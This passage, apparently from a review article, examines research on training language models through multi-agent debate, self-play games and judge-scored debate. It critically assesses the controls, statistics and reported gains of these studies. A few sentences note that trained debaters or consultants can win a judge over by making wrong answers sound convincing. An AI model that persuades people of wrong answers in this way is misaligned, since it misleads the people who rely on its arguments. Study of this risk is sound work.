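| Debate with DPO (MACA) | 44.7% | 74.1% |

The GRPO average on GSM8K does not show two failures, in which the Llama models lost 22.3 and 13.5 points. The fairest comparison is between the two versions that use DPO, where debate did better in all eight combinations of model and test.

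That is good evidence for MACA as a whole, but MACA changes several things at once. The labels come from the second round, the model trains on second-round responses, and the prompts include the peers' work. Debate also produces six responses per question, while the first-round vote uses three. Huang, Chen and colleagues criticised the same kind of imbalance in the first debate experiments. A vote among six independent answers would be the natural control.

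The untrained scores also differ between experiments in the same paper. Llama-3B alone gets 27.9% on MATH in the main results and 40.2% in this comparison, so a gain is meaningful only when measured against the baseline from its own experiment.

Samanta and colleagues tested the effect of peers' responses separately by leaving them out of the training prompts. Including them made the models better at using other copies' arguments, but no better at solving problems alone. Averaged over the four models on MATH and GSM8K, copies trained without peers' responses got 51.9% of first answers right, and copies trained with them got 51.5%. After the copies had read one another's answers, accuracy was 55.3% for those trained without peers' responses and 57.6% for those trained with them.

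### When most of the copies are wrong

Samanta and colleagues give an example of how a false label arises. A flight leaves at 8 pm, the passengers should check in two hours early, and getting to the terminal takes an hour, so they must leave home by 5 pm. The three copies first answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. In the second round, the copy that said 7 pm switches to 9 pm. The copy with the right answer explains that the others are adding the travel time when they should subtract it, but neither adopts its answer.

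The majority answer is now 9 pm, an hour after take-off. DPO would then favor the two wrong responses over the one that found the mistake. A vote on the opening answers would have been a three-way tie, so in this case the discussion replaced an uncertain label with a wrong one that had majority support.

Such cases are common. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority responses were right, and so were 28.1% of minority responses. Training on this split therefore rewards many wrong responses and penalises some right ones. The split still separated right from wrong responses better than the model's own confidence did, with 51.5% of high-confidence responses and 33.2% of low-confidence ones being right.

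These errors are systematic, so they don't average out over many questions. If a model tends to add travel time, its copies will agree on the same mistake in one problem after another, and training will reinforce the tendency each time. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify existing biases. They repeated the cycle of debate and training three times and mostly saw small further gains after the first. For example, Llama-8B's debate score on GSM8K rose from 74.0% to 82.8% after the first cycle, then went to 82.6% and 85.6%. Average accuracy can rise even while the model becomes more certain of particular wrong answers.

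Debate labels worked about as well as a true answer key, even though many of them were false. With DPO, the average accuracy of a single copy of the model on MATH and GSM8K was 51.5% when the labels came from debates and 49.1% when they came from the key. With GRPO, the key was slightly better, at 44.5% against 42.8%. Samanta and colleagues conclude that a model's own consensus can replace human labels.

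But the result also suggests that much of what the model learns may not depend on the labels being right. Many responses in these experiments stopped before stating an answer. Such a response counts as a failure under either kind of label, so training on either kind teaches the model to finish.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning

To fit several copies on their hardware, Samanta and colleagues stored each parameter in 4 bits, which makes a model smaller and slightly less accurate. They also cut off every response at 256 tokens and marked an answer as correct only if the model put it in a particular box notation. A model could therefore score higher by writing shorter solutions and boxing its answers. When copies of Qwen-2B debated GSM8K questions, training reduced the share of responses without a readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%.

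Two results that the abstract presents as generalization to new subjects need particular care. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen-2B's score rose by 16.3 points, but it started from about 0.5%, and the final score of 16.7% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the same model went from 3.8% to 63.4%. An initial score so far below chance shows mainly that the untrained model rarely gave an answer the marking program could read. (The abstract's figure for CommonsenseQA, 11.6 points, comes from Llama-3B, which started at 53.0%.)

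Samanta and colleagues checked in several ways whether the gains hold without these limits. In the most useful check, the models ran at full precision with up to 2,048 tokens, and no response was cut off.

| Model and test | 256 tokens, 4-bit | 2,048 tokens, full precision | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.1% → 60.9% | 95% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 50.8% → 75.5% | 92% |
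| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 48.2% → 54.4% | 41% |

Most of the gain remains in two of the three cases, which is strong evidence that training did more than teach the models to finish in time. With no limit, the trained models' responses were also 22% to 36% shorter than the original models' responses. On MATH, though, more than half of the gain disappears. The limits had also lowered the untrained Qwen-2B's score by far more than training raised it, since the untrained model scored 48.2% without them and the trained version scored 26.8% with them.

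Results were similarly mixed in a test at 512 tokens, using models trained on all three maths sets together. Qwen-2B still gained 15.6 points on MATH and 24.6 on GSM8K. Llama-3B's gain on MATH shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4, and its gain of 10.8 points on GSM8K became a loss of 0.2. Both models scored 23.7% on the science questions in GPQA, no better than guessing. Samanta and colleagues also point to a ten-point gain by Llama-3B on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but that is only four more correct answers on a 40-problem test.

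They also estimated that 69% to 100% of each gain at 256 tokens came from better reasoning. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers attributed none of Qwen-2B's gain on MATH to finishing more responses, yet giving the untrained model 512 tokens raised its score from 10.4% to 32.8%.

The estimate for CommonsenseQA has a different problem, which is that it doesn't account for answer format. Of Qwen-2B's gain of 59.6 points, Samanta and colleagues attribute 18.6 to completing responses and the other 41.0 to better reasoning. But a separate analysis, using a marking program that also accepts phrases such as "the answer is A", attributes 38.2 points to answer format. Some responses may have had both faults, so the 18.6 and 38.2 points may overlap. Depending on how much they do, between about 3 and 21 points remain for reasoning.

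The results without limits are therefore the best guide. They show real improvement on maths problems like those in training, though they cover only three combinations of model and test. They don't show whether the exchange caused the improvement, because this check does not include the models trained on plain votes.

### Compact records in place of transcripts

A model trained on debate transcripts may learn how debaters write as well as which answers are right. Some methods carry this risk, including one of the three in *AgentArk* (2026), which trains a student model to reproduce the raw reasoning of successful multi-agent exchanges. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, remove the transcript before training. Their method, TRACE, is for models that answer questions using retrieved documents, which may contradict what the models learned in training.

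TRACE uses debates only to collect candidate answers. The model to be trained proposes an answer, a larger model criticises it, and a third model decides when to stop. Unlike the methods above, TRACE has an answer key, which it uses to sort the candidates into right and wrong. It then writes short records, each with the question, the documents, a correct answer and, in many cases, a wrong answer from the debate. Labels record whether the model's own knowledge, the documents or both supported the correct answer, and whether the debate moved from a right answer to a wrong one. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the wrong one, without showing the model the arguments. Huang, Sun and colleagues chose this format to keep the model from overfitting to "surface debate language".

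On multi-step questions with one misleading piece of evidence, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.5% with ordinary prompting and 47.6% after TRACE, compared with 43.9% for the best competing method. When the documents were correct, TRACE raised the score from 65.7% to 90.9%, so the model had not simply learned to distrust documents.

Debate accounts for only a small part of this. Over six tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 65.5%. The average fell to 64.1% when copies of the target model took all the roles in the debate, and to 62.8% when Huang, Sun and colleagues used the model's ordinary answers instead of a debate. Removing the part of the method that discourages incomplete answers, such as "First" for "First Lady of the United States", lowered the average to 61.4%. As with MACA, learning to give a complete answer mattered a lot. The case for leaving out the debaters' wording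 is plausible, but the main experiments don't test it by comparing the compact records with full transcripts.

### Traces from a divided task

Other teams train on the full record of copies of a model working together, including how they divide the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, MASS, which does not use debate. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B coordinates the work by assigning parts of a research task, such as preparing data or testing a trading strategy, to other copies. These tasks have no answer key and no single answer to vote on, so the model compares pairs of its own finished projects and ranks them. Lee and colleagues use the best runs as training data, after removing the coordinator's instructions for organising the work.

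They compared students trained on these team records with students trained on records of one copy doing the whole task. Outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged each student's projects against the untrained model's. The best student from team records won 68.3% of the comparisons after processing 28.8 million training tokens, while the best student from single-copy records won 64.0% after 42 million.

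Lee and colleagues suggest that team records are easier to learn from because they separate planning from carrying out a limited assignment. The team records may also have helped because they were better examples, as the outside judges preferred the team's work to the single copy's 85.1% of the time. The comparison also pools four tasks from training with only one new task.

The students learned to work as a team. Given a task with no instructions about organising it, the untrained model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs. After one cycle of training it did so in 48, and after two cycles in 87. Its work on new tasks improved more slowly. On three tasks that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with its untrained version after the first cycle, and 69.9% after the second.

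## Self-play rewarded by an answer key or by the rules of a game

When most copies of a model make the same mistake, training on their majority vote reinforces it. An answer key prevents this, but it also removes the obvious reason to hold a debate, since a developer who has the correct answers can use them as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers still have to show that practice at handling disagreement teaches a model something that solving problems alone does not. Some have also tried competitive games, which need no answer key because the rules determine the winner.

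### Practice on conflicting solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, call their method Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, or SDRL. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 256 maths problems. A solution earns a reward of +1 if its final answer matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. The program replaces any problem on which all eight solutions earn the same reward, since the model could learn nothing from it.
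2. For 128 of the problems, the program picks two of the eight solutions and puts them in a new prompt. It presents one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as the work of another agent.
3. The model writes eight responses to the new prompt (four, for the smallest model tested). The instructions are to list the points of conflict, look for specific errors, switch if the other solution is right and otherwise defend the earlier one.
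4. These responses earn +1 or −1 from the same key. The program compares each response with its siblings, as in GRPO, and uses both stages to update one set of parameters.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that ignores both solutions and solves the problem afresh can still earn +1.

Solutions can be paired at random or by how common their answers are. Suppose five of the eight solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. Random pairing picks any two solutions, and 39% of the possible pairs would agree on the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues think pairs that agree can teach the model to confirm an answer instead of always changing it. Frequency-based pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the runner-up, here 12 and 15, so the two always conflict. The program then shuffles their order, because the most common answer is usually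 more likely to be right. If it always came first, the model could earn rewards by choosing the first answer regardless of the arguments.

### When criticism moves belief towards the truth

Choi and colleagues showed that a language model copy's expected accuracy stays the same when it only counts the answers of equally reliable peers. Liu, Chen and colleagues extended that analysis by letting each copy also judge the arguments it reads, which they call private critique.

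As before, let the right answer have weight $a$ out of $n$, so that a copy's belief in it is $p = a/n$. The copy then hears $k$ peers who are on average as reliable as it is. Its own critique adds a further weight $m$, of which a share $c$ goes to the right answer. The expected change in belief is

$$\frac{a + kp + mc}{n + k + m} - p = \frac{m(c - p)}{n + k + m}$$

The peers' answers cancel out. Belief drifts towards the truth only if the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the copy already did ($c > p$). If $c < p$, belief drifts away from the truth.

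For example, a copy with weights of 2 and 1 is right two times in three. If it hears one peer and its critique adds a weight of 1, with 90% on the right answer, its expected accuracy rises by 4.7 points, from 66.7% to 71.3%. A second such round adds 2.7 points and a third adds 1.8. The gains shrink because each round increases the total weight, so new evidence counts for less, and because a critique of fixed quality adds less as the copy becomes more accurate.

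This theorem shows what training would have to improve, but not that training improves it. Liu, Chen and colleagues assume that debate training makes critique favour the truth in this way, and support for that assumption has to come from their experiments.

They also estimate how much less a vote helps once the copies have read the same solutions. If $r$ is the correlation between their answers, $N$ copies are worth only

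$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

independent ones. Five copies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. At that correlation even a thousand copies would count as less than two.

The formula can indicate the direction of a change in accuracy, but it can't predict scores. It comes from an upper limit on the vote's error rate, and that limit is very loose for small groups. For five independent copies choosing between two answers, each right two times in three, the limit on the probability of error is 3.6, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

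### Better debaters, with more training

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared SDRL with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that they also used as the training algorithm inside SDRL. They trained both versions of each model on the same 17,000 maths problems. The tests were MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and the American competition sets AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In each debate, five copies of the model answered, read one another's answers, revised once and then voted. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with frequency-based pairing for SDRL.

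| Model | Training | One answer | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| | SDRL | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| | SDRL | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| | SDRL | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

With ordinary training, debate scored almost no higher than a vote among the opening answers, much as Choi and colleagues had found. After SDRL, it scored 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points higher. Random pairing also helped, but the two larger models scored about two points lower in debate than with frequency-based pairing.

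The averages give each test equal weight, and the three competition sets contain only 100 problems in total. On the largest model, SDRL raised the debate score by 2.9 points on MATH500 and by 7.5 to 11.2 points on the competition sets. Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged five runs of each debate, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having so few problems.

Both methods ran for 200 steps, but SDRL trained on more responses because it added a second stage. For the two larger models, each step included 1,024 second-stage responses in addition to the usual 2,048, or 50% more. The gain in the table therefore combines the effects of debate practice and more training.

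Liu, Chen and colleagues partly addressed this with a shorter run on the 4B model. After 125 steps, SDRL had used about 384,000 responses, slightly fewer than the baseline's 410,000. Its debate score was 55.8%, still 2.9 points above the baseline, but its vote before debate scored 51.8%, one point below the baseline. So with a similar number of responses, SDRL beat the baseline only in debate. There is no comparable run for the 8B model, which showed the largest improvement in single answers, 3.6 points.

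The comparison between debating and voting is also uneven, because a debate with one revision produces ten answers while the vote before it uses five. In a separate test of the same models, the trained 8B model scored 65.0% with a plain vote, higher than its debate score of 61.6%. That vote used 32 answers to each competition problem and four to each MATH500 problem. The prompts and scoring software differed, and 32 answers take more compute than ten, so this test doesn't settle which method is better for the same compute. Comparing the debate with a vote among ten answers from the trained model would settle it.

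### What changed in the revisions

The theorem predicts that useful revisions will outnumber harmful ones, and they did in the 4B model. After ordinary training, 5.3% of answers changed from wrong to right during a debate and 3.3% from right to wrong. After SDRL, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%. These figures are the most direct evidence that SDRL improved how the model handles disagreement, because they don't depend on how good the opening answers were.

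A language model also graded the written critiques out of 9, and the average rose from 3.17 to 3.74. Much of the gain came from critiques that pointed to particular steps (from 0.69 to 0.91 out of 2) and engaged more with the other solutions (from 0.68 to 0.84 out of 2). The score for whether the criticism was correct rose less, from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3, and it hardly changed on AIME 2024.

Part of the improvement may also come from familiarity, because the SDRL model had practised on thousands of prompts that contain other solutions and the baseline model had practised on none. The test prompts were worded differently and contained five solutions instead of two, so the SDRL model had learned more than how to answer one prompt template. A stronger control would use the same amount of extra training to have the model revise its own solution without seeing another.

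Even after SDRL, debate lowered the 4B model's score on MATH500, the easiest test, from 87.0% to 85.9%. In one problem, the copies had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. Some copies went on to give the coefficient of k, which wasn't required, and more copies did the same after reading their long solutions. In this case study, wrong answers averaged 7,121 tokens before the debate and right ones 2,227. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that long, mistaken solutions dominate what the copies read.

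The skill carried over only weakly outside mathematics. On four multiple-choice tests, whose subjects included commonsense, medicine and human preferences, SDRL models scored 73.8% after debate, compared with 70.7% for the baseline. They already led by 1.7 points in the opening vote. Debate then raised their score by 0.2 points and lowered the baseline's by 1.2, so the training mostly kept debate from lowering scores. On news summaries, each round of debate made the text less similar to the human-written reference, regardless of how the model had been trained.

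### Rewarding critics for beating the first answers

SDRL gives a revised answer the same reward on an easy problem as on one that the other copies got wrong. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward critics specifically for correcting mistakes. Starting from a model of 1.5 billion parameters, they trained three generators to answer maths questions, then three critics to answer after reading the generators' work. Each model had its own share of the training data, as in Subramaniam and colleagues' method.

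Leaving aside a small bonus for brevity, a critic's advantage is

$$A = 2\,(\text{critic is right} - \text{share of generators who are right})$$

where "critic is right" counts as 1 or 0. If all three generators are wrong, a correct critic gets +2. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2.

The full system averaged 41.9% over five maths tests, while the original model averaged 39.9% in the same roles. Working alone, the trained generators scored 36.7% and the original model 36.1%, so most of the gain appeared only in debate. When Pulici and colleagues trained the critics with the ordinary GRPO advantage instead, the system scored 0.8 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

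The new advantage may have only a small effect, training critics in much the same way as a plain reward for being right. The generators' score is fixed before the critic responds, so the formula subtracts the same amount from every response to a given question. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, this changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. GRPO's other terms make this only approximately true.

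Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often critics corrected the generators' consensus, which was 19.6% of questions for their system and 18.5% for the original model. But another small model, which was no better than the original overall, reached 19.3%. They also acknowledge that they did not compare their system with a vote using the same amount of compute. That comparison matters because their system writes about 34,000 tokens per question.

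### Taboo: a word game with an automatic winner

Games make it possible to train two opposed players without a judge who might be fooled. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realising. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess and loses by announcing a wrong one. If the turns run out, the game is a draw. A program can decide the result by searching the text for the word.

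The open models of the time could not reliably follow these rules, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate games played by GPT-4. They then ran three rounds of self-play, in each of which a model played both sides over a large vocabulary and trained on the winning side's moves. They also mixed in general instruction data to protect the model's other abilities.

The average score of LLaMA-2-7B on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. A control trained on more instruction data after imitation, instead of self-play, reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for perhaps 1.4 points of the 3.4-point gain. A larger model, Baichuan-2-13B, showed a similar pattern.

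Cheng and colleagues also tried two cooperative guessing games and concluded that competition was important, since models trained on those games scored below the untrained model. But for one of the games, Twenty Questions, the imitation stage had already lowered the score to 46.4. Self-play then raised it by 1.4 points, about as much as the first round of Taboo did. For the other game, in which players guess a city, self-play lowered the score by 0.7 points. The results don't separate the effect of competition from the effects of the choice of game and the quality of the imitated examples.

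### SPIRAL: noughts and crosses, poker and trading

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, dropped the imitation stage and let the model learn from fresh games throughout training. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026. The model plays three games against itself:

- **Noughts and crosses**, where both players can see everything.
- **Kuhn poker**, which has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and may bet, call or fold, so bluffing is possible.
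- **Simple Negotiation**, where two players trade goods such as wheat and wood that are worth different amounts to each of them.

The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every turn contains written reasoning followed by a move, and training adjusts the probability of both.

One difficulty is that some roles are easier than others. The first player in noughts and crosses wins more often, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good play. Liu, Yu and colleagues keep a running average $b$ of the reward for each role in each game, and subtract it from the result $R$:

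$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

If first players average +0.3 and second players −0.3, a win counts as about +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second, and a loss as about −1.3 and −0.7. As in MADA-RL, subtracting the average is mainly meant to reduce noise, but it had a large effect here. Without it, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its average score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

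With the separate averages, training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. The games contained no questions from those tests. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave the same average, with a margin of about half a percentage point.

| Training | Average on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
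| Poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |
| Imitation of a larger model's poker games | 37.4% |
| Poker by self-play | 43.4% |
| Imitation of a larger model's play in all three games | 39.7% |
| All three games by self-play | 44.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems | 46.0% |
| Maths problems, then the three games | about 48% |

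Imitation training used 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, and doubling that number made no difference. So the gain from self-play does not come only from seeing games played well.

### Better reasoning, or any reinforcement learning?

Training against a fixed opponent, with the same poker game and the same kind of reward, did not raise the test scores. This is the best evidence that not just any reinforcement learning would have raised them. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain that a model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, whereas in self-play the opponent keeps improving.

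Another explanation is that the fixed opponents were too strong at first. After 16 steps, the model had a win rate of 0% against Gemini. When the model loses every game, the rewards can't distinguish good moves from bad ones. In self-play, the model wins about half its games from the beginning. The failure may show only that a model needs some successes to learn from.

A more direct test would keep self-play the same but decide the winners by coin toss. If test scores still rose, the content of the games could not be the reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues mention evidence that even arbitrary rewards can strengthen useful habits a model already has, but they don't include this control.

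Several results suggest that much of the improvement in base models comes from learning to use abilities they already had. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions. Before self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. At poker it won 21.5% and the random player 31.3%. Its games against itself lasted 1.7 moves on average before training and 9.6 after. Results this poor before training probably came from breaking the rules or failing to state a readable move, rather than from reasoning poorly about the board.

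A dice game that was not part of training shows the same thing. The base model won 0.2% of its games, but after self-play on any one of the three training games it won about 98%. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no such game training, also won about 98%. Since noughts and crosses does not teach much about dice, the models that did well probably share the ability to take a turn properly.

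The gains also depended heavily on how much training a model had already had.

| Model | Before | After three games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The three base models gained eight points or more, while the two that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained two or less. The base models' scores before and after training are also not quite comparable, because Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the untrained models worked examples in their prompts and tested the trained ones without any.

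This is compatible with their online overview of *SPIRAL*, which describes self-play as "automatically selecting generalizable Chain-of-Thought patterns from pretrained LLMs". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. On this view, the games make good existing ways of reasoning more frequent rather than creating new ones.

To find out which ones, they had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. By the end of training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. For instance, a poker player who holds the jack and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling and one by folding, so folding is better.

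These figures show that similar habits occur in the games and in mathematics, but not that the habits transferred from the games to mathematics. Working through cases is a standard mathematical technique, and a model trained on maths problems might use it just as often. Counting the habits in such a model as well would show how much of their use in mathematics is due to the games.

Some evidence does suggest that self-play teaches more than good form. The self-play model did better than the imitation model on harder versions of the training games. In poker with five cards instead of three, it won 50.1% of its games against Gemini, while the imitation model won 28.6%. The DeepSeek model, which already reasoned well, improved slightly after the same kind of self-play, whereas imitation lowered its score by 2.1 points. Adding games after maths training raised the 4B model's score by about two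 points, although nobody tested whether the same amount of further maths training would have done as well.

For a model that already follows instructions and reasons in writing, one or two points is therefore a better estimate of the gain from these games than ten. Even a gain that small is notable, because the training uses no questions, answer key or judge.

Game training may also make models more useful to one another. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model by self-play on strategic games and then placed it in existing multi-agent systems. Performance rose by up to 10.0% on AIME and by 3.5% on average across all the tests. A team can improve because its members cooperate better or because each gives better answers alone, so the team's score has to be compared with that of a single copy, as in the SDRL experiments.

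## Debaters trained to persuade a judge: the New York University experiment

Unlike noughts and crosses, a debate about a short story has no rules that determine who won, so it needs a judge. A debater can win over the judge either by having the better case or by making a weak case sound strong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that training debaters to win would mostly reward better cases. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael at New York University tested this by training a small open model to win debates and measuring whether the judge's verdicts became more accurate.

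### Earlier debates about hidden stories

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, including many science-fiction stories. On the hard questions, most people choose a wrong answer after 45 seconds with the story but the right one when they can read for as long as they like. For each debate, the experimenters keep the right answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones, and assign one to each debater. Both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their speeches, in which software marks the quotations that really come from the text.

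Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are fiction, and their human judges usually gave each answer a chance close to 50% before a debate began. With people as debaters, debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 in their place, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was poor at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. When human consultants defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. A model trained to persuade might argue for wrong answers more convincingly than GPT-4 did, so these results couldn't show how well debate would work with such a model.

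*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reported the first attempt at such training. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and reinforcement learning rewarded each speech according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The debaters learned to win more often. Judge accuracy also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was training the judge on the correct answers at the same time. Both figures average over debaters of many strengths, so they measure the judge's progress. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the same judge more accurate. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so the debates helped, though less than a comparison with random guessing (50%) would suggest.

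Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them. They used best-of-N sampling: GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing.

| What the judge had | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
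| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also held a tournament among debaters of different strengths. The judge was more accurate when copies of a more persuasive debater argued with each other, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This suggested that training debaters to win would help judges. But best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already writes, while training could produce new ways of winning.

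In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extended beyond stories. When judges could not see the source article, they were more accurate with a debate than alone, except for the weakest judge. The results were mixed when the judge and the debaters had the same information. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse judging debates between copies of itself than answering directly. Choosing the best of four speeches hardly changed judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign for training debaters, since this best-of-N selection was meant to imitate training.

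### From verdicts to preference pairs

Arnesen and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 8B that can read texts of more than 10,000 tokens as the debater. They first fine-tuned it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. About a fifth of the speeches came from the human debaters in the 2023 experiment, and the rest came from the GPT-4-Turbo debaters of Khan and colleagues.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which also needed fine-tuning. The ordinary version was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half the time. A consultant could easily have exploited such a judge, which would have made debate look good by comparison. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human judges' verdicts so that it gave each answer a more realistic probability, then left it unchanged while the debaters trained.

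In each debate, both sides write an opening speech at the same time. They then read both openings and each write a second speech. To find out which speeches work, Arnesen and colleagues let one debater, the target, write two alternatives at every turn:

1. The target writes two openings for its assigned answer. The opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits in two, one branch for each of the target's openings. In each branch the target writes two alternative second speeches.
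3. The judge reads the four resulting transcripts and gives a probability that the target's answer is right.
4. A second speech gets the score of its own transcript. An opening gets the average score of the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose the judge's probabilities are 85% and 75% in the first branch, and 70% and 50% in the second. The first opening scores 80% and the other 60%. This gives three pairs of speeches to compare: the two openings, and the two second speeches in each branch.

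Ordinary DPO would record only which speech in a pair scored higher. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the speeches have scores $C_0$ and $C_1$, the training target for the probability that the first is better is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant, set to 7 for debate. For the two openings this gives $\sigma(7 \times 0.2)$, or about 80%. For the second speeches in the first branch, which scored 85% and 75%, it gives about 67%. Training moves the model's own relative preference towards these targets, where ordinary DPO would push it towards 100% in both cases. Small differences in the judge's confidence, which may be noise, therefore have little influence. In a trial, this version of DPO produced stronger debaters than the ordinary one.

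Arnesen and colleagues ran two debates on each of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained a model on these, collected another 7,512 pairs from the improved model, and trained a final version on both sets. They trained consultants in the same way, except that the judge received arguments from only one side.

### Four percentage points

Training made the debater better at winning. In a tournament among versions saved at different points in training, the version that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its debates and the final version won 67%. When those two debated each other, the final version won 82.5% of the debates.

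The judge was also right about 4 percentage points more often on 433 new questions when two copies of the final model debated than when two copies of the imitation model did. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). A 4-point difference on 433 questions couldn't give such a small p-value if each model had debated each question only once, so the calculation must include repeated debates or several saved versions of the model. The p-value also doesn't account for variation between training runs, because all the saved versions came from the same final run, so another run might produce a larger or smaller improvement.

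Consultancy training brought no comparable gain. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end, but its accuracy did not improve, so consultants became more persuasive whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. If accuracy stayed at its overall average of 68%, the judge went from accepting 54% of right answers to 68%, and from 18% of wrong answers to 32%.

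Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two fairer forms of consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side. In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters combine the two scores. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all the saved versions, so it understates accuracy with the final debater. "Harder" questions are the 34% on which the imitation model, when free to choose, picked the wrong answer to defend.

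| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, but seven of those come from giving the judge an argument for each answer and letting it compare them. At most two points can come from the debaters' replies or from what they learned in training.

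To separate the effect of replies from the effect of training, Arnesen and colleagues also trained new debaters and consultants to give one speech each. A one-speech debate has no replies, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in double consultancy, and only the training differs. Judges were as accurate as in two-speech debates, so the second speeches had not measurably improved accuracy. At the start of training, debaters and consultants were equally useful to the judge, but in the second half, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant.

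This is the best evidence in the paper that competing against an opponent in training matters, but debate's lead over the last version of the consultant was not statistically significant. The one-speech consultants had shown some upward trend, but it was too noisy to distinguish from chance. Longer training might have widened or closed the gap.

### More quotations and weak replies

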